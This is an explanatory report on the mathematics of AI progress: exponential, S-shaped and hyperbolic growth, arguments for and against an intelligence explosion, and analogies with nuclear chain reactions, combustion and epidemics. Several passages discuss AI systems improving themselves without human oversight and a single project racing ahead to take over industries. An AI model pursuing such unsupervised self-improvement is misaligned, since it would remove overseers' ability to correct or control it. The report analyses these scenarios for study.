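# The Shape of AI Progress: Exponential Growth, Saturation and the Intelligence Explosion

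## What do exponential, S-shaped and hyperbolic growth mean?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems can do more, or that the same abilities cost less. Several measures of that progress have grown roughly exponentially for years, and AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. Economists, computer scientists and AI companies disagree about how this feedback will affect the pace of progress. Growth might stay exponential, speed up into an "intelligence explosion" (a phrase the mathematician I. J. Good coined in 1965), or slow and level off near some ceiling. Each outcome corresponds to a short equation, and much of the disagreement is about which equation fits.

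### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic plots

The speed of growth of a quantity A, written dA/dt, is the amount it gains per unit of time. Its growth rate is that speed divided by A, usually expressed as a percentage. An account that holds £1,000 and grows at a speed of £50 a year has a growth rate of 5% a year. Once it holds £2,000, it earns £100 a year, which is twice the speed at the same rate.

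Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate. In symbols:

dA/dt = kA

Here k is the growth rate. If A starts at A₀, its value at time t is A₀e^(kt), where e is about 2.718. A doubles in a time of 0.69/k, however large it already is (0.69 is roughly the natural logarithm of 2). Conversely, a quantity with a fixed doubling time grows exponentially.

People often mistakenly use "exponential" to mean "fast". *Exponential growth* (2020), by medical statisticians at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, uses the example of Covid-19 in the UK. The country had 11 confirmed cases on 23 February 2020, and for the rest of that month the count never rose by more than a dozen in a day. By 23 March it had reached 12,647, with 2,335 new cases on that day alone. Growth was roughly exponential throughout the month, with cases doubling a little more often than every three days.

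Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Each tick on a logarithmic axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000), whereas each tick on an ordinary axis adds the same amount (0, 5, 10, 15). Exponential growth multiplies A by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so it climbs the same distance up a logarithmic axis every year. The natural logarithm of A₀e^(kt) is ln A₀ + kt, which is a line with slope k. CEBM fitted a line to the logarithm of the Covid counts and found a slope of 0.251 a day. Dividing ln 2 (about 0.69) by 0.251 gives a doubling time of 2.76 days.

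On a logarithmic plot, the slope of any curve is its growth rate. If the curve bends downwards, the growth rate is falling, even if the quantity still gains more each year than it did the year before. If the curve bends upwards, growth is faster than exponential.

### The logistic and hyperbolic laws

Nothing physical grows exponentially for ever. The logistic law is the simplest way to write in a ceiling, K:

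dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth slows to a stop. This slowing near a ceiling is usually called saturation. On ordinary axes, the curve is S-shaped and is steepest at half the ceiling, where the proportional growth rate has fallen to half its original value.

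The American Institute of Mathematics' textbook chapter *Population Growth and the Logistic Equation* applies the logistic equation to world population. Between 1998 and 2010, the growth rate fell in a nearly straight line as the population rose. Extending that line to a growth rate of zero gives a ceiling of 12.5 billion people. This estimate was possible only because the population was already about halfway to the ceiling and its growth had visibly slowed. Logistic and exponential curves are almost identical far below the ceiling, which is why the AI company Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that its own exponential trends "may actually turn out to be S-curves". It considers that unlikely because it has seen no bend yet.

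Hyperbolic growth departs from the exponential in the other direction. Its law raises A to a power:

dA/dt = kA^p, with p greater than 1

The feedback exponent p measures how strongly the size of A affects its own growth. Doubling A multiplies its speed of growth by 2^p. At p = 1, the speed doubles along with A, so the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. At p = 2, the speed quadruples, so the growth rate doubles with each doubling of A, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times then shrink like the terms of 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, a sum that never exceeds 2. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and the curve approaches a vertical line at a definite date.

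The same formula also covers slower growth. As the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), p = 0 gives a straight line on ordinary axes, p = ½ gives growth with the square of time, and any p below 1 gives growth that eventually falls behind every exponential. (Ord and several other authors write r instead of p.) Ord proposes the term "singular growth" for any growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in a model. Hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind, but growth can also outrun every exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.

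### The three laws compared

Let all three quantities start at A = 1 with k = 0.7 a year. Give the logistic a ceiling of 1,000 and the hyperbola an exponent of 2. At the start their growth rates are practically identical, at 70% a year. (Because growth compounds continuously, a rate of 70% slightly more than doubles the exponential within a year.)

| Years | Exponential | Logistic (K = 1,000) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
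|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 3.33 |
| 1.4 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 1.43 | 2.7 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 5 | 33 | 32 | – |
| 10 | 1,097 | 523 | – |
| 15 | 36,300 | 973 | – |

After six months, an observer with slightly noisy measurements could not have told the three curves apart. The hyperbola doubles first in 0.71 years, then in 0.36, then in 0.18, and goes to infinity at 1/0.7 = 1.43 years. The exponential and the logistic stay within about 3% of each other for five years. The logistic reaches its turning point at a height of 500 shortly before year 10, when the exponential has already reached 1,000.

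The date of the vertical line depends strongly on the exponent. With p = 1.1 instead of 2 and everything else unchanged, the line moves from 1.43 years to 14.3 years. After one year the quantity is 2.07, barely above the exponential's 2.01.

### What a model's infinity means

Using a hyperbolic model doesn't require believing that anything will become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes it. Physicists treat an infinity in an equation as a sign that the equation stops describing the system somewhere before that point, where something it left out becomes important. Likewise, the date at which a hyperbolic model reaches infinity is the latest time by which the model must have failed, not a prediction of infinite ability. In mathematics, "singularity" means only this kind of breakdown, though futurists have given the word other meanings.

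A model that must eventually fail can still be accurate over the period that matters. Exponential growth also fails in the long run, but epidemiologists use it to model the opening weeks of an outbreak. Suppose the hyperbola in the example has the same ceiling as the logistic, so that its law becomes dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K). The quantity no longer becomes infinite, but it still reaches 10 after 1.29 years and 990, nearly its ceiling, after 1.44. That growth takes about eight weeks, compared with 13 years for the ordinary logistic.

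AI progress could therefore follow an S-curve and still include an intelligence explosion. Hardly anyone disputes that progress must level off somewhere, but that leaves open how high the ceiling is and how suddenly progress reaches it.

### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

All this assumes a quantity A with a sensible scale, but general ability has no agreed scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players' strength. Elo is a logarithm of something more basic, the odds of beating a given opponent, so the same programs have improved exponentially in those odds. Both descriptions are correct. The choice of scale is much more open for "intelligence" than for chess, so a claim that intelligence grows exponentially means little unless the units are stated.

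Economists who model AI progress mostly avoid this problem by working with quantities that do have natural units. One of these is compute, the computing power used for AI, which developers count in arithmetic operations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates compute by use. Training compute is used to produce a model, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, including those doing research. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among the three.

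Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. When better methods halve the compute needed, algorithmic efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple yardstick, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings, or one every nine months. The research group Epoch AI, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a faster pace from newer models' scores on many tests. In that estimate, the training compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year, so efficiency doubles every four to five months. The first figure measures progress on a single old target, while the second measures progress at the moving frontier.

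In the models of AI research that follow, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. As Ord observes, a model in which A explodes therefore describes an explosion in efficiency, and a further argument is needed to show that AI systems would become smarter as well as cheaper.

### Recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

Authors use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in 2026 that "we are not there yet". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it as AI helping with its own research and development, with each better system helping more. Ord's definition is broader and includes cases where people do almost all the work, as well as cases where the gains soon fade. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky,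 who established the term in the 2000s, used it more strictly, requiring that the improvement increase the system's capacity to improve, not only its performance on tasks.

Usage can vary within one company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", a phrase that allows for a supervised kind. Recursive self-improvement is already under way by the broad definitions, but not yet by Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues object that the broadest definition, a technology contributing to its own improvement, fits almost any technology in history. They avoid the term and ask instead whether growth accelerates.

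From here on, recursive self-improvement means AI systems contributing to the research that produces better AI systems, whether or not people are still involved. This broad definition does not assume a particular result, and such feedback is compatible with exponential, S-shaped and hyperbolic growth. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that even proven gains in a system's ability to improve itself over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

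"Intelligence explosion" also has no settled definition. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, so only singular growth qualifies. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave the 25 researchers they interviewed a much weaker definition, in which AI builds better AI, "faster and better than the last time", the result is exponential growth, and past some point the process needs no people. Taken literally, "faster and better" conflicts with exponential growth, because if each generation arrives sooner than the last and brings a larger percentage gain, the doubling time shrinks and growth is faster than exponential. With definitions this different, two people could agree on every number in the table above and still disagree about whether it contains an explosion.

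This report uses a sense that lies between them. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven research makes AI capabilities rise far faster than before, even if growth stays finite and may end at a ceiling. The hyperbola with a ceiling of 1,000 would count, and so would a jump from one exponential to a much steeper one. Steady exponential growth at the old rate would not count, however capable AI eventually became.

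## Why would self-improving AI cause an intelligence explosion?

I. J. Good was already making the case for an intelligence explosion in the 1950s. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that people would put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an explosion "will clearly occur" at that point. The version people still quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

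1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explains why the process should repeat, which Ord notes is only implicit in Good. If people designed a machine that is better at design than they are, it can design a machine better than itself, and so can its successor. But the machines could keep improving forever without an explosion, because Good's premises leave open how much better each machine is than the last and how long it takes to design.

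Suppose the first machine has ability 1 and takes a year to design a successor that is 10% better. The table shows four ways the sequence could continue. The figures are rounded, and smoothed between generations.

| Later generations | Ability after 10 years | After 20 years | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 10% each, one year apart | 2.6 | 6.7 | exponential |
| Gain 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, one year apart | 1.21 | 1.21 | levels off |
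| Gain 10% each, each taking 10% longer than the last | 2 | 3 | straight line |
| Gain 10% each, each designed 1.1 times as fast as the last | 11 | infinite from year 11 | hyperbolic |

In every row, each machine designs a better one. Good's one reason to expect a big step was that he thought it fairly probable that engineers who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. That covers only the first jump beyond human level. To expect an explosion from later generations, one needs a reason to expect the bottom row, or at least a very steep version of the top row.

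### Faster and more numerous researchers

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, supplied such a reason. Machines that do computer science make computers cheaper, and cheaper computers mean more machines doing computer science. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote this as two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and starts at 1. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is spending on machines, scaled so that R = 1 would buy machines equivalent to the whole human community in one year at the starting price. The constant a is 0.173, which makes x double every four years while the community stays at its original size.

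The second equation closes the loop. If the community doubles, x doubles every two years instead of four. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates, and the community follows the hyperbolic law with an exponent of 2. Solomonoff put the infinity roughly 4½ years away for R = 1, 11 years for R = 0.1 and 21 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait only about five times as long.

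Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He thought the weak point of the equations was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, for which he admitted having "only a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought it very likely that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold within 11 years.

A shorter version is better known. In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the researchers experience them. Once the researchers are themselves computer programs, they get through the next two years' work in one calendar year, then in six months, then in three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to four years. (Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.)

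Both versions assume that doubling the research effort doubles the rate of progress, indefinitely. The history of computer chips counts against this. Chip makers employed many times more researchers in the 2000s than in the 1970s, yet the doubling time stayed roughly the same, whereas Solomonoff's second equation predicts that it would shrink. Solomonoff suspected that machines would do better than people because the parts of one large machine can share ideas far more fully than people can by talking. That is possible, but it was a guess. Yudkowsky's series has the added problem that researchers who think twice as fast can't get a chip factory built in half the time.

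### Smarter researchers

Chalmers distinguishes this "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion, in which the machines get smarter, not just faster. Either could happen without the other. The case for growing intelligence depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it holds, a machine 10% smarter than its maker can build one 10% smarter than itself, and the gains don't shrink, unlike those in the second row of the table.

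Chalmers regards this as the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one to attack. He defends it by saying that small differences in ability seem to have large effects on what people design. His example is Alan Turing, whose designs led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is thin evidence, because Turing drew on a long mathematical tradition and other people were designing computers at around the same time. A comparison between two humans also can't show much about machines far along in a series.

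Chalmers points out, though, that the thesis only needs to hold until the machines are far beyond people. If that means a hundred times human ability, 49 generations are enough when each is 10% more capable than the last. The argument also works for any ability that helps to produce more of itself, so it doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. Chalmers gives programming as an example, but leaves open whether other abilities would rise along with it.

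Even if the thesis is true, it implies only the exponential growth in the top row of the table. Chalmers adds another premise to argue that superintelligence would follow soon, by which he means within decades: the machines will run on hardware much faster than brains. An explosion to infinity requires each generation to be both smarter and faster than the last. If each is 10% smarter and twice as fast, Yudkowsky's series applies, and infinitely many generations fit into four years.

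Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed self-improvement as an investment problem. An AI can use its thinking to develop better algorithms or get more computing power, which increases its capacity to think. The outcome depends on how much additional capacity each reinvestment produces, and Yudkowsky outlines three possibilities.

In the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work, so w units of work yield an improvement of only log(w). With w = 100 and natural logarithms, the AI gains 4.61 units. Reinvesting them raises the figure to 4.65, where it levels off. In the "intelligence combustion", AI behaves like the world economy, which has long reinvested its discoveries and grown roughly exponentially. Machines gradually take over more of the work and growth settles at a higher rate, with the economy perhaps doubling in anything from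 a month to a year. In the "intelligence explosion", an AI improves itself so quickly that it doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy.

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue for an intelligence explosion. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in brainpower did not become exponentially harder to find. The economic record may also understate what AI could do, because people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains. The reinvestment argument is the stronger of the two, since Yudkowsky himself calls the evolutionary comparison incredibly oversimplified.

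### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same issue into one line in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives the formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimisation power, the effort that goes into making the system smarter, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. The formula is true by definition, so whether it predicts an explosion depends on how the two quantities change. Bostrom expects effort to rise when AI nears human level, because success attracts money. It then reaches a point he calls the "crossover", after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself and effort grows with its ability. He also expects recalcitrance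 to stay level or fall for a while, since a project could buy more hardware or let its AI read the whole internet. He concludes that the rise from human level to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, though he doesn't exclude decades.

If effort is proportional to intelligence after the crossover, the feedback exponent depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system gets smarter. Growth is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant and linear if it rises in proportion to intelligence. Growth is hyperbolic only if recalcitrance keeps falling, and a one-time gain in hardware or available text can't keep it falling. A commenter on the reading-group notes adds that developers would probably have used up such gains before reaching human level. This proved right for text, since language models were trained on much of the web long before they could do research.

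The notes also illustrate how weak the feedback can be before the crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

### One project or the whole economy

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on a blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. ("Foom" is their word for a very sudden rise.) Both expected AI to transform the economy, but they disagreed about whether a single project could get far ahead of everyone else.

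Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that keeps its best tools secret and uses them to make better tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which built the computer mouse, working hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s, partly to speed up its own work. Although Engelbart had seen early what computers would make possible, his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

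Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input. He thought an AI that rewrites itself would be more like human brains, which did take over the world from other animals, than like Engelbart's office software.

Hanson's alternative would still be fast by ordinary standards. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes his forecast that the world economy, after a transition of about a decade, may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Hanson doubts the "local" version, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI architecture and races ahead. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes this description in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

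So far, each side has been partly right. Frontier AI comes from large companies with enormous budgets and close rivals, as Hanson would have expected. But one general method, training large neural networks on lots of data, has produced abilities from translation to programming. This fits poorly with the idea that each ability requires slowly accumulating its own small insights.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the dispute over speed more precise in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Even a "slow" takeoff would be extraordinary, because doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

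Slow takeoff in this sense is also compatible with hyperbolic growth. With an exponent of 2, successive doublings might take eight years, then four, two and one, which meets the definition, as does any hyperbola with an exponent up to 3. A fast takeoff therefore needs an exponent above 3 or a break in the curve. Christiano thought a break unlikely because AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. But output may lag behind ability. If a company kept its best systems for its own research, AI could improve smoothly for years and the economic statistics would still show a sudden jump.

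### Objections to the whole idea

Some critics dispute the explosion itself, not just its speed. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence is always tied to a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain without them would achieve little, and most of what people can do depends on civilisation's tools and stored knowledge. On this view, the body, environment and culture would soon limit the gains from improving the brain alone. He added that science is already a self-improving system, and that it has advanced roughly linearly while the number of scientists and the power of their computers grew exponentially.

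Environment clearly matters, but so does the brain, since a chimpanzee raised in a human family doesn't become an engineer. An AI can also learn from what civilisation has already written down, and developers can run many copies of it at once, so Chollet's argument applies more to a lone machine than to Solomonoff's community of ten thousand. Chollet's point about science is harder to answer. Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings, but the effort put into science has grown exponentially, which suggests that each advance has taken more effort than the one before.

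In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake", meaning that the further researchers get in understanding a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go on. They were thinking mainly of the human brain, and expected that AI would need a much deeper science of cognition. That expectation now looks wrong, because developers have trained capable neural networks without such a science. Good had already suggested in 1965 that an artificial neural network might largely handle meaning without its designers having a detailed theory of it. The complexity brake could still slow AI research if each improvement in method takes more work to find than the last.

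The philosopher David Thorstad brings several of these doubts together in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He disputes the hypothesis that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through recursive self-improvement, that this growth will accelerate, and that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and thinks neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides it. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that slow steps delay fast ones, and that physical limits eventually constrain growth. He also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance.

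Defenders can answer that progress can still accelerate as ideas become harder to find, if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. They can also question the scale on which performance looks linear. Neither answer shows that an explosion will happen, and Thorstad's argument establishes that those who predict one bear the burden of proof.

### What researchers could measure

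Researchers can estimate the quantities behind several of these disagreements. Whether gains shrink from one generation to the next depends on how much algorithmic efficiency improves for each doubling of research effort, and past research provides data on both. Companies can record how long each model takes to produce its successor. They can also test how close the crossover is by comparing the speed of their research with and without AI. For Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute, the relevant evidence is how far the leading developer is ahead of its rivals and whether that lead is growing. Statistics on world output are enough to show whether Christiano's definition is met, but they would settle the matter too late to serve as a warning.

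Experiments can test the proportionality thesis on today's models by measuring whether the better ones are also better at AI research. But an intelligence explosion requires the thesis to hold for systems far more capable than any that exist, and the only evidence about those systems is extrapolation.

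## What do chain reactions, combustion and epidemics show about runaway growth?

The word "explosion" comes from physics and chemistry, where scientists can measure the feedback behind runaway growth and often calculate what it will do. Fission causes more fission, heat produces more heat, and infected people infect others. How such a process grows depends on its gain per cycle (how many new events each event causes), its generation time (how long that takes) and whatever eventually brings the gain down. If the gain g and the generation time T stay constant, then over a time t the process multiplies by

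g^(t/T)

This is exponential growth if g is above 1 and exponential decay if it is below 1.

### Nuclear reactors

When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape, and other atoms absorb some of them without splitting. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1, continues at a steady level if k is exactly 1 (criticality), and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

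Because each generation is so short, even a k slightly above 1 causes rapid growth. In an example from West Texas A&M University lecture notes, k is 1.01 and a generation lasts a thousandth of a second. The number of neutrons then grows 22,000-fold in one second, too fast for any operator to react.

Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons are released late. Most are "prompt" neutrons, which come out at the moment of fission, but about 0.65% come from fragments that decay seconds later. HyperPhysics' *Control Rods for Fission Reactors* calculates the effect for k = 1.001, at which the reaction doubles in 693 generations. If all the neutrons were prompt, each generation would take 0.001 seconds and the reaction would double in 0.69 seconds. The delayed neutrons take 14 seconds on average, which raises the mean generation time to 0.092 seconds and the doubling time to 64 seconds, almost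 a hundred times longer.

This works only while the chain reaction needs the delayed neutrons to keep going. Once k exceeds 1 for prompt neutrons alone, the reaction grows at the rate they set. This threshold, called prompt criticality, is only about 0.65% above ordinary criticality.

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team ran the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, on 2 December 1942. They had stacked graphite and uranium in layers, and each layer raised k because a smaller share of the neutrons escaped. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and below criticality each one starts a chain that dies out after producing 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting the first. This total grows without limit as k approaches 1, so the team could tell when they were getting close to the threshold.

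The team left a metal foil in the pile overnight and measured its radioactivity in the morning. Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) reports that the radioactivity rose from 42 counts a minute at layer 15 to 1,940 at layer 47 and 12,400 at layer 54. The square of the pile's effective radius divided by the count fell steadily and was on course to reach zero at about layer 56, and the team stopped at layer 57.

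With all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips out, k was about 1.0006. Yudkowsky puts it at 0.9946 for prompt neutrons alone, so the pile could not have sustained the reaction without delayed neutrons. Fermi gives a doubling time of about a minute, while later accounts give two minutes for the first run. (HyperPhysics' figures for the neutrons would make it 106 seconds.) When Fermi announced that the reaction was self-sustaining, he said "the curve is exponential" (Atomic Archive, *The Curve is Exponential*). At two minutes per doubling, the reaction grew about 16,000-fold over the 28-minute run, yet its power peaked at only half a watt, according to the US government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. With one strip a centimetre beyond its critical position, the reaction took about four hours to double.

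### Nuclear bombs

A bomb uses prompt neutrons alone, with k far above 1. Suppose k is 2 and each generation takes about 10 nanoseconds, the figure in Reed (2017), *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*. In the 1943 lectures recorded in the *Primer*, the physicist Robert Serber told the scientists who would design the bomb that splitting a kilogram of uranium-235 would take an estimated 80 or so generations. The blog post *The Los Alamos Primer — Section III* (Intel Today, 2017) corrects this to 81, because a kilogram contains 2.56 × 10²⁴ nuclei and 2⁸¹ is 2.4 × 10²⁴. At 10 nanoseconds each, 81 doublings take 0.81 microseconds. Half the energy comes out in the last 10 nanoseconds and 99.9% in the last 100.

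The chain reaction in an atomic bomb grows exponentially, as it did in Fermi's pile, but its doubling time is billions of times shorter. Exponential growth is therefore sufficient for an explosion if the generation time is short enough.

A real core flies apart before most of its nuclei can split. Fission heats the metal, which expands, and neutrons then escape more easily through the less dense metal. As Reed explains, criticality depends on the core's radius multiplied by its density. When the radius grows by 1%, the density falls by about 3%, so the product falls by about 2%. In a core of two critical masses, the chain reaction stops after the core expands by only about a centimetre. Reed estimates that after 66 generations, a 60-kilogram core has released less energy than a ton of TNT but is already expanding at 10 kilometres a second. But 15 more doublings take only 0.15 microseconds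 and multiply the energy released by 33,000.

The chain reaction in the Hiroshima bomb stopped after splitting only about 2% of the uranium, a little over a kilogram, but that was enough to destroy a city.

### Thermal runaway

A neutron is no better at splitting nuclei when there are a billion others around. Heat is different, because a hotter mixture reacts faster, so the growth rate itself rises as the reaction proceeds. The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov described this feedback in the Nobel lecture *Some problems relating to chain reactions and to the theory of combustion* (1956). The walls of a vessel carry heat away in proportion to how much hotter the gas is than the walls, while the heat from the reaction rises roughly exponentially with temperature. In suitable units the balance is

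dθ/dt = ψe^θ − θ

Here θ measures how much hotter the gas is than the walls, and each one-unit increase makes the reaction about 2.7 times as fast. Time is in units of the vessel's cooling time, which is how long the vessel would take to lose about two-thirds of its excess heat if the reaction stopped. The Semenov number, ψ, measures the heat the reaction produces relative to how easily the vessel loses heat.

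Heat production and loss balance when ψ = θe^(−θ). The right-hand side is at most 1/e, or about 0.368, so when ψ is larger than that, the reaction produces heat faster than the vessel loses it at every temperature. Cartwright (2020), in *Thermo-kinetic explosions*, gives ψ > 1/e as the condition for a well-mixed gas to explode. At ψ = 0.36 the gas warms to θ = 0.81 and stays there, while at ψ = 0.37 it explodes.

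At ψ = 0.37 the explosion takes about 55 cooling times, because heat production exceeds heat loss by very little when θ is near 1. At ψ = 1 it takes only 1.4. Semenov mentions delays of minutes or hours before ignition. A system that has been quiet for a long time may therefore still be above its threshold.

Once the gas is hot, heat loss hardly matters. If we ignore it and rescale time, we get dθ/dt = e^θ. If θ starts at 0, the solution is θ = −ln(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. θ is only 0.7 at t = 0.5, 2.3 at t = 0.9 and 6.9 at t = 0.999. Ord points out that this curve lags behind every hyperbola until the last moment, so even more of the rise comes at the end than on a hyperbola.

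Real gas runs out of fuel. As *Thermal instability and runaway criteria* (2012) notes, Semenov's classical theory ignores this and treats the supply as an "infinite pool". *Analytical solutions of the Arrhenius-Semenov problem for constant volume burn* (2023) includes it, for a vessel that loses no heat, by multiplying the reaction rate by a power of (1 − λ), where λ is the fraction already burned. A simple version is

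dλ/dt = (1 − λ)e^(10λ)

The fraction burned now follows a very lopsided S-curve. The reaction is fastest when 90% of the fuel has gone, at 810 times its starting speed, whereas a logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. Burning the first tenth of the fuel takes 58% of the time needed to burn 99% of it, and burning the first half takes 98%. Anyone who waited for the curve to bend before deciding that it had a ceiling would have less than 10% of the fuel left.

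Some gases explode without heating up first. Their reactions produce free radicals, which are reactive fragments of molecules that create more free radicals. The gas explodes when the radicals multiply faster than the vessel's walls remove them. Semenov found that phosphorus vapour just below this threshold could stay in contact with oxygen for days with no detectable reaction, but a tiny change in the pressure or the size of the vessel could set it off. He pointed out that nuclear reactions have the same kind of threshold, because they also depend on whether the particles that sustain them multiply faster than they are lost.

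### Epidemics and microphone feedback

Epidemiologists call the gain per cycle the reproduction number, R. Its starting value, R₀, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. With R₀ = 3 and a generation time of five days, cases double about every three days. If each generation took a year, cases would double every seven or eight months.

As an epidemic grows, it leaves fewer people to infect. If a fraction s of the population is still susceptible, R is R₀ × s. With R₀ = 3, R falls to 1 once two-thirds of people have caught the disease, and the number of infectious people then starts to drop. Those who are still infectious keep infecting others, so in the simplest model 94% of people eventually catch the disease. The total number of people infected follows an S-curve, while the number infectious at any one time rises and falls.

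Changes in people's behaviour can also push R below 1 long before a disease runs out of people to infect. Britain's first wave of Covid-19 receded in spring 2020, while most of the population was still susceptible, because people had drastically reduced their contacts.

Microphone feedback also grows exponentially at first. A microphone picks up sound from a loudspeaker, an amplifier makes it louder, and the loudspeaker plays it back. In Ord's example, the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, so each trip takes about a tenth of a second. If the sound gets 10% stronger on each trip, it grows 2.6-fold in a second. At three metres, with the same gain per trip, it grows nearly 14,000-fold in a second. But the amplifier's power is limited, and as it nears that limit, the gain per trip falls to 1. The sound then stays at full volume until someone moves the microphone or turns the amplifier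 down.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

For AI, the equivalent of k would be how much further improvement each improvement sets off. Yudkowsky made this comparison in the blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) to show that a process can keep repeating the same step and still change abruptly. Each fission works the same way at k = 0.9994 as at k = 1.0006, but the reaction settles down at the first value and keeps growing at the second. In 2013 he used k to label his three scenarios: the fizzle has k below 1, the combustion has k slightly above 1, and the explosion has k far above 1 for prompt neutrons.

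These labels can mislead, because any constant k above 1 gives exponential growth. Hyperbolic growth requires k to rise or the generation time to shrink. The nuclear criticality threshold, k = 1, separates decay from exponential growth, whereas a feedback exponent of 1 separates slower-than-exponential growth from faster-than-exponential growth.

Even with feedback below the critical level, AI could multiply the pace of research without making progress self-sustaining. People do AI research whether or not AI helps, much as uranium emits neutrons on its own. Suppose each advance that people make leads AI to add k further advances of the same size, each of those adds another k, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) times what people contribute, which is twice as much at k = 0.5 and ten times as much at k = 0.9. If k rose toward 1, the multiple would climb ever more steeply, as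 the counts from Fermi's foil did before layer 56.

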